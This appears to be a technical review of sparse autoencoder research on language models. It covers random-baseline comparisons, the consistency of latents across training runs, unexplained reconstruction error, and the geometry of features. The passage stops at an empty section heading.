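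Korznikov and colleagues trained these partly random SAEs and ordinary SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, with 32 latents per dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma. In their main comparison, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability (fully trained SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 on sparse probing (0.72) and 0.73 on the RAVEL editing test (0.72). Their best explained variance was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. A separate test on artificial data added to the researchers' doubts about reconstruction scores.

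No single design achieved all of these results. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each activation.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
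| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly at editing. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing, which is about what Karvonen and colleagues got from the raw coordinates at this layer. The two studies may not have used exactly the same tasks, but the comparison suggests that the gap between 0.72 and 0.66 matters more than it looks. With five latents, the best partly random SAE makes about a third more errors than the trained one.

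### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder is the closest rival overall, and it has much more freedom than its name suggests. Let $u$ be a latent's starting direction and $t$ a direction the SAE would benefit from learning, at right angles to $u$. Any direction $v$ can be written as

$$v = a\,u + b\,t + c\,r, \qquad a^2 + b^2 + c^2 = 1,$$

where $r$ is at right angles to both. The rule requires $a \geq 0.8$, so $b^2$ can be at most $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$. The latent can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with the target, and it does so at $v = 0.8u + 0.6t$.

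This is the typical case, because two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. The closest of 73,728 random directions to a given target would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. A latent starting in that direction could raise its cosine to about 0.67 by moving as far as the rule allows. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any latent being able to point exactly at a given target is below $10^{-315}$, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly at its target.

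They also tried stricter limits. For a minimum cosine of $\tau$, the same derivation gives a greatest possible cosine of $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$ with a target at right angles to the start:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Greatest cosine with the target | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
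| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The results at 0.95 support Korznikov and colleagues. The editing score falls only from 0.72 to 0.68 when each direction can move by at most 18 degrees, so a good score doesn't require directions that match concepts closely. But allowing 18 degrees of movement rather than none makes a large difference to both editing and explained variance. Tens of thousands of small, learned adjustments can evidently have a large combined effect, so an SAE with those adjustments is a poor substitute for a random one.

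The frozen decoder in the first table also benefits from the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations. It therefore keeps the information that PCA would use. With directions spread evenly, as in the second table, explained variance drops from 0.57 to 0.43. Even the better version leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE, and the best frozen decoder of any type at this layer reached an explained variance of only about 0.58. On editing, where copying nothing would score about 0.5, frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62 in single runs with an L0 of 160 or more, while trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74.

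### What each design leaves free to learn

Sparse probing and automated interpretability both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder therefore still allows the encoder, the most important part for these tests, to be trained. Freezing the encoder is a stricter control, and it led to much worse interpretability scores. Only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, while the average for the trained SAE was 0.90.

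The frozen encoder scored 0.64 on probing, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some latents in a large dictionary will match a concept by chance, which could also inflate the scores of trained SAEs. But the 2,304 raw coordinates score about as well as these 73,728 random directions, so the size of the dictionary seems to add little. It is more likely that many concepts in this benchmark affect so much of the activation that almost any set of measurements detects them to some extent.

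Editing has a different weakness, which is that the mask researchers train for RAVEL can choose many latents. Even if their directions are poorly aligned, together they can cover the part of the space that needs to change. This would explain how the soft-frozen decoder can match a trained SAE on editing but do worse on single-latent probing.

The editing result also rests on one layer of one model. At layer 19 of Gemma, ordinary SAEs scored 0.51 and the partly random ones scored 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, ordinary SAEs scored 0.53 and the partly random ones scored 0.48 to 0.52. All of these scores are close to the score for copying nothing, so the small gaps between the two kinds of SAE mainly show that neither kind could edit these facts at those layers.

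Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the trained SAE was significantly better than each partly random one across all the layers and designs. It was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. They had only three runs per design, so the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences. It is too strong to say that the partly random SAEs match the trained one, although many of the gaps are smaller than a believer in SAEs would have predicted.

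Their evidence against relying on reconstruction is stronger. The soft-frozen versions of newer designs explained as much variance as a fully trained SAE of the original ReLU type. Ordinary training also makes most of its progress in reconstruction before the directions have moved far. One JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its directions were still close to their random starting points, and 86% at the end. Researchers who saw only the 80% figure might well have assumed that the SAE had found the model's features.

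Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suspect, but do not claim to have confirmed, that the encoder learns to pick useful combinations from a large stock of nearly random directions. In their view, a new SAE that clearly beat all three partly random designs would offer stronger evidence that it had learned real features.

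## Do two training runs find the same latents?

SAE training starts from random values set by a seed, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. If the activations contain a fixed set of sparse directions and training recovers them, runs with different seeds should find the same latents. A latent that appears in only one run may depend more on the starting values than on the model.

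A direction can be repeatable without being interesting. Most neurons and principal components are hard to interpret, though both are repeatable. Neurons do not depend on a seed, and the principal components of a given set of activations are the same every time, apart from their sign, as long as no two have equal variance.

### Matching latents across runs

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to look for each latent's counterpart. If $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ in one run and $d'_l$ are the directions in another, the usual test computes the highest cosine,

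$$c_j = \max_l \; d_j \cdot d'_l,$$

and counts latent $j$ as shared if $c_j \geq 0.7$, an angle of at most 46 degrees. Chance alone almost never produces such a match. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best of 3,072 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.13. But matched latents can still differ a lot, because at a cosine of 0.7 about half of one direction's squared length lies at right angles to the other.

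Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter test. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same counterpart and both cosines reached 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents passed. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% passed, although both runs used the same data in the same order. Overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or more of them were active at once, and it rose with longer training.

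Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on detection. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the SAE from that other run would probably have missed the country-name latent.

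### Why the most important latents repeat least

Delisle and Tan found in five models that the latents that matter most to the model are less likely to reappear in another training run than latents overall. They set one latent at a time to zero, measured how much the model's prediction loss rose, and ranked the latents by that rise. Between 5% and 11% of the top 50 had a match in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary.

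These five models (GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models) have massive activations that put at least 93% of the variance along PC1. In two Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents repeated.

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to the many ways in which an SAE can rebuild PC1. Let $v$ be its direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. An SAE could use one latent that points along $v$, or it could use two latents tilted 60 degrees away from it:

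$$d_+ = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u.$$

If an activation has length 100 along $v$ and both latents are active at 100, their parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is $100v$. A second run could use a direction $u'$ at right angles to both $u$ and $v$ instead of $u$. Both runs would reconstruct PC1 perfectly, but the cosine between any latent from the first pair and any from the second would be 0.25, far below the threshold.

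The same cancellation makes these latents look important. Setting $d_-$ to zero leaves $50v + 87u$, so the model receives a large value along $u$ that was never in its activation. To check this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent.

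Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned latents "tiles". Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use, and at most 2.6% of them recurred across runs. A few dictionaries also contained one or two latents almost parallel to PC1, and these appeared in every run.

How many important latents repeat across runs also depends on how researchers measure importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's positive values with other positive values of the same latent, instead of with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents repeated across runs. In Pythia-1.4B, still only 27.5% did. Ranking latents by the effect of zeroing them therefore exaggerates the disagreement between runs in some models, but a gentler test does not eliminate it.

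### Two remedies

One remedy is to penalise large latent values. In the example, the tilted pair needs values totalling 200 to produce what a single aligned latent produces with 100, but TopK training does not penalise the larger total. Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to the TopK objective on GPT-2. The share of the top 50 that repeated rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

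With the penalty, the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 grew from 65 to about 1,300 per run, so the penalty did not simply replace the tiles with one clean latent. These latents still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of the partly aligned latents now repeated across runs, compared with 3% before. The penalty seems to make different runs settle on similar arrangements, which may not be the arrangement the model uses.

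Repeatability can be misleading on its own. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest penalty raised sharing across the whole dictionary from 62.5% to 92.8%, but it also reduced L0 from 64 to about 8 and increased the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 23% to 54%.

The other remedy is to subtract PC1 from every activation before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that repeated rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Researchers with an existing SAE can get a similar result by excluding from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excluded at most 4% of latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 repeated.

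The new top latents were also somewhat more useful. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 latents. This never worked with the original ranking. When they removed PC1 before training, it worked in 7% of cases in GPT-2, 38% in Pythia-1.4B and 2% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Neither the retraining nor the new ranking makes the rest of the dictionary much more consistent between runs. Only 44% to 68% of all latents had a match in another run, with or without PC1 in the training data.

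### How much the other latents vary

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, give a more hopeful figure, an average cosine of 0.80 between paired latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs on average. The studies differ in several ways at once:

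| Study | Activations | Latents | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feed-forward output | 32,768 | 8 billion | 42% shared |
| Delisle and Tan | Ten models, residual stream | 2,048 to 32,768 | 5 million, reused | 47% to 66% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | 500 million | Average cosine 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 1 billion | 75% shared on average |

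The average cosine can differ from the share of pairs that match. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the usual test. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries, so a typical SAE may do worse. Rarely active latents were much less consistent. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents active on fewer than 2.4 tokens in a million, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active ones.

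The amount of training data strongly affects how many latents two runs share. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used Paulo and Belrose's strict test to compare SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matching latents was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so a researcher who tracked only reconstruction would stop training while most latents still didn't match.

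This experiment varied the data but may have used the same seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. If they did, runs with different seeds might match even less.

More data does not completely solve the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents still had a match in at most one run in twenty.

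### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. They call the first group stable and the second unstable. The unstable latents were active less than half as often, and their descriptions were more likely to mention fragments of words. Removing unstable latents did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity.

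This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important latents are unstable. The likely reason is that the studies used different activations. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs explained only 89% of the variance, which would be surprisingly low if PC1 still held about 97% of it, as it does in GPT-2's raw activations. Gerasimov and colleagues had probably excluded or rescaled the extreme tokens, which would have left little for tiles to reconstruct.

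Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they covered much the same part of the space in each run. The leading directions of one run's unstable set described another run's set almost as well as its own. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs often end up with different axes within a shared subspace, just as two maps of the same town can use differently rotated grids.

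They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. They also found the plane, but the directions of their latents within it varied between runs, so those latents recurred only about 25% of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupy a subspace much larger than a plane, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some of the overlap between runs is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their artificial example does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

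Their most useful control was a GPT-2 with random weights. SAEs trained on it could still get high detection scores, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments, but hardly any of the SAEs' latents were stable. Unlike interpretability scores, repeatability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one.

### When two latents count as the same

The cosine test compares only directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) also considers when latents are active and how they affect the model's output. Two latents can match completely on one criterion and not at all on another. For example, if one run splits a latent for family words into one for the start of a sentence and one for everywhere else, the two can have the same direction but never be active together. Other latents can be active on exactly the same tokens but point at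 right angles to each other.

To compare when latents are active, Suvorikova and colleagues use

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,q_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t p_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t q_t^2}},$$

where $p_t$ is the value of latent $j$ from one run on token $t$, and $q_t$ is the value of latent $k$ from the other run on the same token. It is 1 if the values are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together. They then give each latent a weight equal to its share of the total squared activity, and look for the cheapest way to move all the weight from one dictionary to the other. Moving weight between latents costs more when $\rho_{jk}$ is low. A latent can divide its weight among several counterparts, so the method can describe partial matches.

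Two SAE training runs on a tiny model trained on children's stories each produced a latent that responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. The second latent was apparently broader, a difference that a yes-or-no test of whether the two matched would have missed.

On three larger models, including GPT-2, the least active latents, which together produced 10% of the total activity, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch. The most active latents, which produced 50% of the activity, accounted for 16% to 29%. Counting every latent equally therefore makes two dictionaries look more different than their typical outputs are.

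### Arbitrary directions or a sample of real features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features. The latents that fail to repeat across runs might be arbitrary, or the model might have far more features than one dictionary can hold, so that each run finds a different sample of them.

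Some latents must be much harder to find again than others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every latent on Pythia-160M had a 42% chance of a match in each other run, as in the simplest version of the sampling explanation, only about 1% would still be unmatched after eight more runs.

A mixture of common and rare latents could produce both figures. For example, 60% of latents might have a 69% chance of reappearing in any given run, and the other 40% a 2% chance. If the rare latents are samples of real features, each run finds about 2% of those features, so the layer would need to represent about 650,000 of them. That is possible under superposition, but it is a lot for a layer with 768 dimensions.

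Experiments with known features show that disagreement between runs has more than one cause. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on data built from 800 features. The average cosine was 0.75 between latents and true features but only 0.60 between runs, because each SAE had too few latents to represent most of the features. When they used 160 latents for 80 features, the SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.95, but the cosine between runs was only 0.77 because the spare latents differed from run to run.

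Some of the disagreement also comes from the SAE's encoder. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best sparse combination of directions separately for each activation. Across two language models and two image models, the average cosine between runs was 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for six types of SAE. On an image model, the new method found about 9,000 repeatable directions, while an ordinary SAE found 4,000. In Pythia-160M, one ordinary SAE latent for baseball corresponded to several narrower latents from the new method, for team names, pitching and field positions.

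These extra directions are good evidence that a single SAE misses some repeatable structure, as the sampling explanation predicts. But they did not make known concepts easier to detect in the language models. In artificial data, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across runs and recovery of the true features, but they caution that agreement does not prove recovery.

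Neither explanation accounts for all the latents. The tiles are arbitrary, since many other sets would rebuild PC1 equally well. Many unstable latents probably reflect a choice of axes within a shared subspace, and if so, it is better to study the subspace than any one latent. The Supreme Court latent looks more like a sample of something real, because the abbreviations are a pattern in the text. But the second run did not find this latent, so it is unclear whether the model represents that pattern with its own direction.

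## What structure do sparse autoencoders miss?

Every SAE leaves part of each activation unreconstructed. Even an SAE that reconstructed activations perfectly could miss structure, because a list of latents does not explain why their directions lie where they do, and the SAE may spread one concept over many latents. Researchers have found some of the missing structure with linear regression, principal components and plots of the latents.

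### What the reconstruction leaves out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error vector, $e = x - \hat{x}$, where $x$ is an activation and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations, all from after the 200th token of a passage, which excluded the massive activations at the first token. They fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation, $e \approx Bx$, and tested it on new activations. It explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the error's squared length even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

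If the error were random noise, $B$ would explain none of it. $B$ would explain all of PCA's error, because PCA drops the same directions from every activation. $B$ explains part of the SAE error, which suggests that SAEs also consistently neglect some directions. $B$ is useful only for diagnosis, since computing $Bx$ requires the activation that the SAE is supposed to approximate.

Larger dictionaries reduce the predictable part of the error but hardly affect the rest. For SAEs with an L0 near 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the curve

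$$\mathrm{FVU}(M) \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317},$$

while the part that $B$ could not predict stayed at about 12.2% of the variance. The curve implies these values:

| Latents | Variance unexplained | Linearly predictable part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

The last row is an extrapolation, and in some other layers the remainder does shrink a little as dictionaries grow.

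Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part consists largely of features the SAE has not yet learned, along with dense components that do not suit a sparse description. The remainder may be mostly error that the SAE introduces itself, for example by giving its latents the wrong values. One of their tests uses the length of the error. Suppose a vector $x$ is a sum of features at right angles, each either absent or present with a fixed strength $s_i$. Then the vector $a = \sum_i s_i f_i$ satisfies

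$$a \cdot x = \sum_{i\ \text{present}} s_i^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2,$$

so a linear probe can predict the squared length exactly. The probe worked less well on the remainder than on the predictable part, which suggests that the remainder contains fewer sparse features. New SAEs trained on each part pointed the same way, but only weakly. They left 59% of the remainder's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and their latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.

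Both parts of the error, including the remainder, damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. A slower, more accurate search for the latents' values reduced the total error slightly but left the remainder almost unchanged. The main cause of the remainder is therefore probably the dictionary, the limit on active latents, or both, rather than the encoder.

### Where the latents lie

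Jake Mendel of Apollo Research argued in 2024 that flawless descriptions of latents would still leave out information in the latents' directions, even if the latents reconstructed activations perfectly. Suppose one researcher tells another what every latent means and how active it is on every text, but not its direction. The second researcher gives each latent a random direction and builds a copy of the activation space. Mendel claims that this copy would contain much less information and that a model could make less use of it. Sharing the decoder matrix, which lists the original directions, would fix the copy but explain nothing, because nobody understands what the matrix contains.

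The superposition hypothesis doesn't explain why the relative positions of feature directions would matter. It assumes that the directions overlap only because they cannot all be at right angles, so the overlaps should be meaningless. But Mendel points out that the weekdays form a circle in the right order, that plots of latents place related ones side by side, and that when a larger dictionary splits a latent into several, the positions of the new latents reflect their meanings. It is unclear whether explaining these patterns requires an addition to the superposition hypothesis, a different theory, or just a separate explanation for each case.

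A later reviewer of the post agreed with its main point but objected that the full set of correlations between features already contains nearly all of the interesting geometry. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how correlations could produce it. They trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. It reconstructs word $i$ as

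$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $f_j$ is 1 if word $j$ appears and $w_j$ is its learned direction. The usual account treats the sum over other words as noise. But passages that mention December often mention Christmas, so an overlap between the two directions makes the reconstruction more accurate. The autoencoder arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they usually appear with. Words also clustered by topic when the autoencoder had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training penalised large weights.

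If language models behave like this toy autoencoder, researchers could derive part of the geometry from a complete record of which latents are active together, but not from reading the latents' descriptions one at a time.

### Geometry at three scales

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for such geometry in Gemma-2-2B. At the smallest scale, the researchers searched for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", by computing the differences between pairs of directions and clustering those differences. Among the SAE's latents they found mostly noise. They then tried early-layer activations for words with known relations, such as countries and their capitals, but the shapes were poor there too, partly because one strong direction tracked word length, which differs greatly between pairs such as "Switzerland" and "Bern". Clearer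 parallelograms and trapezoids appeared after they applied linear discriminant analysis, which uses the relation labels to find directions that separate the relations.

Li, Michaud and colleagues report no null model for this test. It needs one because linear discriminant analysis in 2,304 dimensions can separate a few hundred word pairs even with random labels. Shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis would have been a simple check.

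At the middle scale, "The Geometry of Concepts" grouped 16,000 latents by whether they were active in the same 256-token blocks, then compared these groups with clusters based on the latents' directions. Latents for code and mathematics, for example, lay in one region. The groups and clusters matched more closely than they did when the cluster labels were shuffled, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier that predicted a latent's group from its direction beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

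These figures rule out chance, but with thousands of latents, even a moderate association would be many standard deviations from zero. Part of the association could also be mechanical, because an activation vector that strongly activates one latent tends to activate others with similar directions. An SAE trained on a random network would be a stricter null model.

At the largest scale, Li, Michaud and colleagues measured the variance of the latents' directions along their own principal components. At layer 12, the variance of the nth component fell roughly as n^−0.47, so the hundredth component had about 11% of the variance of the first. The decline was gentler in the first and last layers they report, and for raw activations than for latents. Their null model was an isotropic Gaussian, the easiest kind to reject. They also tested for clusters against a Gaussian with the same covariance,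 but they describe the middle layers both as the most clustered and as scoring low on a measure that should rise with clustering.

### How an SAE breaks up a curve

An SAE may use more latents than it needs for reconstruction when the extra latents can lower its training loss. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained L1-penalized SAEs on points from a circle. Four latents are enough to reconstruct every point, but SAEs with 8 or 24 latents reached a slightly lower training loss because each latent responded to a shorter arc.

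The L1 penalty explains most of this. If $n$ evenly spaced latents rebuild each point exactly from the two nearest directions, the latents' values add up on average to

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. A real encoder can only approximate these values, but the incentive is the same: extra latents reduce the penalty even when the reconstruction has nothing left to gain.

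Latents spent on a common curve are not available for rarer features. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a curved feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it receives $n$ latents. Michaud and colleagues show that if $\beta < \alpha$, the number of features an SAE covers grows only as

$$M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, ten times as many latents would cover only 6.8 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common curve took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. However, when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, real SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents. Nobody knows which case is closer to the features in language models, so the number of wasted latents could be enormous or negligible.

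Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have since tested SAEs on curves in a real model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In compact capture, a few latents serve as shared axes for the whole curve. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group describes the whole curve. On artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, compact capture was best when about four latents were active at once.

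When sentences given to Llama-3.1-8B varied only in a temperature, a year, a colour or a similar quantity, a few principal components of the activations showed a smooth curve or surface. Moving an activation along it, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the model seems to use this geometry. SAEs of five types all spread the geometry across many more latents than it had dimensions. Some of the latents for years tracked the decade, and others tracked the last digit, becoming active once every ten years. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) gives the example of temperature, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end of the curve and one about extreme heat covers the other. Both labels are correct, but neither shows that the model places temperatures on a scale.

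Bhalla and colleagues tried to put the pieces back together. They recorded each latent as active ($s_i = 1$) or inactive ($s_i = -1$) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

$$\ln p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j.$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active and $J_{ij}$ for its direct link with latent $j$. Latents that share a curve have strongly positive links if they are active together, or strongly negative ones if each covers a different part of the curve. Grouping latents by these links recovered the known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed an unfamiliar one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

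The cosine between latents' directions did not recover the groups. This is compatible with *The Geometry of Concepts*, because that study compared broad topics over 256 tokens, while a "cold" and a "hot" latent can belong to the same curve even if they are rarely active together. The comparison of grouping methods used only nine latents from three concepts. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable".

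Another option is to build groups into the SAE. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which learn small blocks of directions and keep or drop each block as a whole. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that a whole colour circle can then switch on as one unit. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than ordinary latents did, but this result is for activations from an image model rather than a language model.

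### What each type of SAE assumes

An SAE's activation rule also determines which concepts it can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* derives this from the region of space in which a latent is active. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from all others. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents for each input. This suits concepts that differ in direction, but it assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

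These limits appeared in tests on two artificial datasets. The first contained clusters at different distances from the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU latents isolated an outer cluster with an F1 of 1, but never exceeded about 0.5 on an inner cluster that no hyperplane could separate from the rest of the data. The second contained five clusters, whose dimensions ranged from 6 to 126. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $K$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other SAE types used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

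In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) also introduce SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. SpaDE isolated both the inner and the outer cluster perfectly. But it assumes that distance separates concepts, and the experiments covered only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas many concepts in text occur together. They conclude that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs, because two SAEs can score alike but find different concepts.

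All these designs also assume that each token's activation is independent of the ones before it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the preceding 500 activations could explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one. By chance, 500 random directions would capture about 12% of the variance if it were spread evenly across 4,096 dimensions. The activations' intrinsic dimension also rose steadily through a passage, whereas it stayed nearly constant in a null model built to have the same statistics at every position. An SAE with a fixed L0 may therefore activate too few latents for tokens late in a text. The paper's alternative first predicts what it can of each activation from the context, then applies a sparse code only to the remainder.

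### Does a bag of latents behave like an activation?

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, ran a test close to Mendel's thought experiment. They built artificial activations from the latents of one of Bloom's SAEs and checked whether these affected GPT-2 as real ones do. They moved a real activation in an early layer towards a target in small steps and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest. On average, this was step 41 when the target was another real activation, and step 52 when it was a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

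The table shows how much the results for each target differed from those for real targets. The score is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so 0 is a perfect match. Nearer targets tend to cause earlier changes, so the researchers repeated the test with steps proportional to the distance to the target.

| Target | Fixed steps | Proportional steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random point, same mean and covariance | 0.44 | 0.62 |
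| Random latents | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for how often they are active | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents also matched for cosines with the strongest latent | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude from the results with fixed steps that a bag of latents is not enough and that the angles between latents matter. But with proportional steps, random latents did slightly better than the matched ones. Much of the advantage of matching the cosines seems to come from producing targets closer to the starting point.

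Their other experiment is better evidence for Mendel's view. A real activation usually sits on a plateau, where small changes hardly affect the final layer. The artificial activations lacked these plateaus. Those with matched cosines were about as sensitive as random points with the right mean and covariance, and those matched only for frequency were even more sensitive. Reconstruction error accounted for little of the difference. The study covers one layer of one small model, but here the latents added nothing beyond the mean and covariance, although they had clearly helped when used as targets.

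### Gains and losses on the same concept

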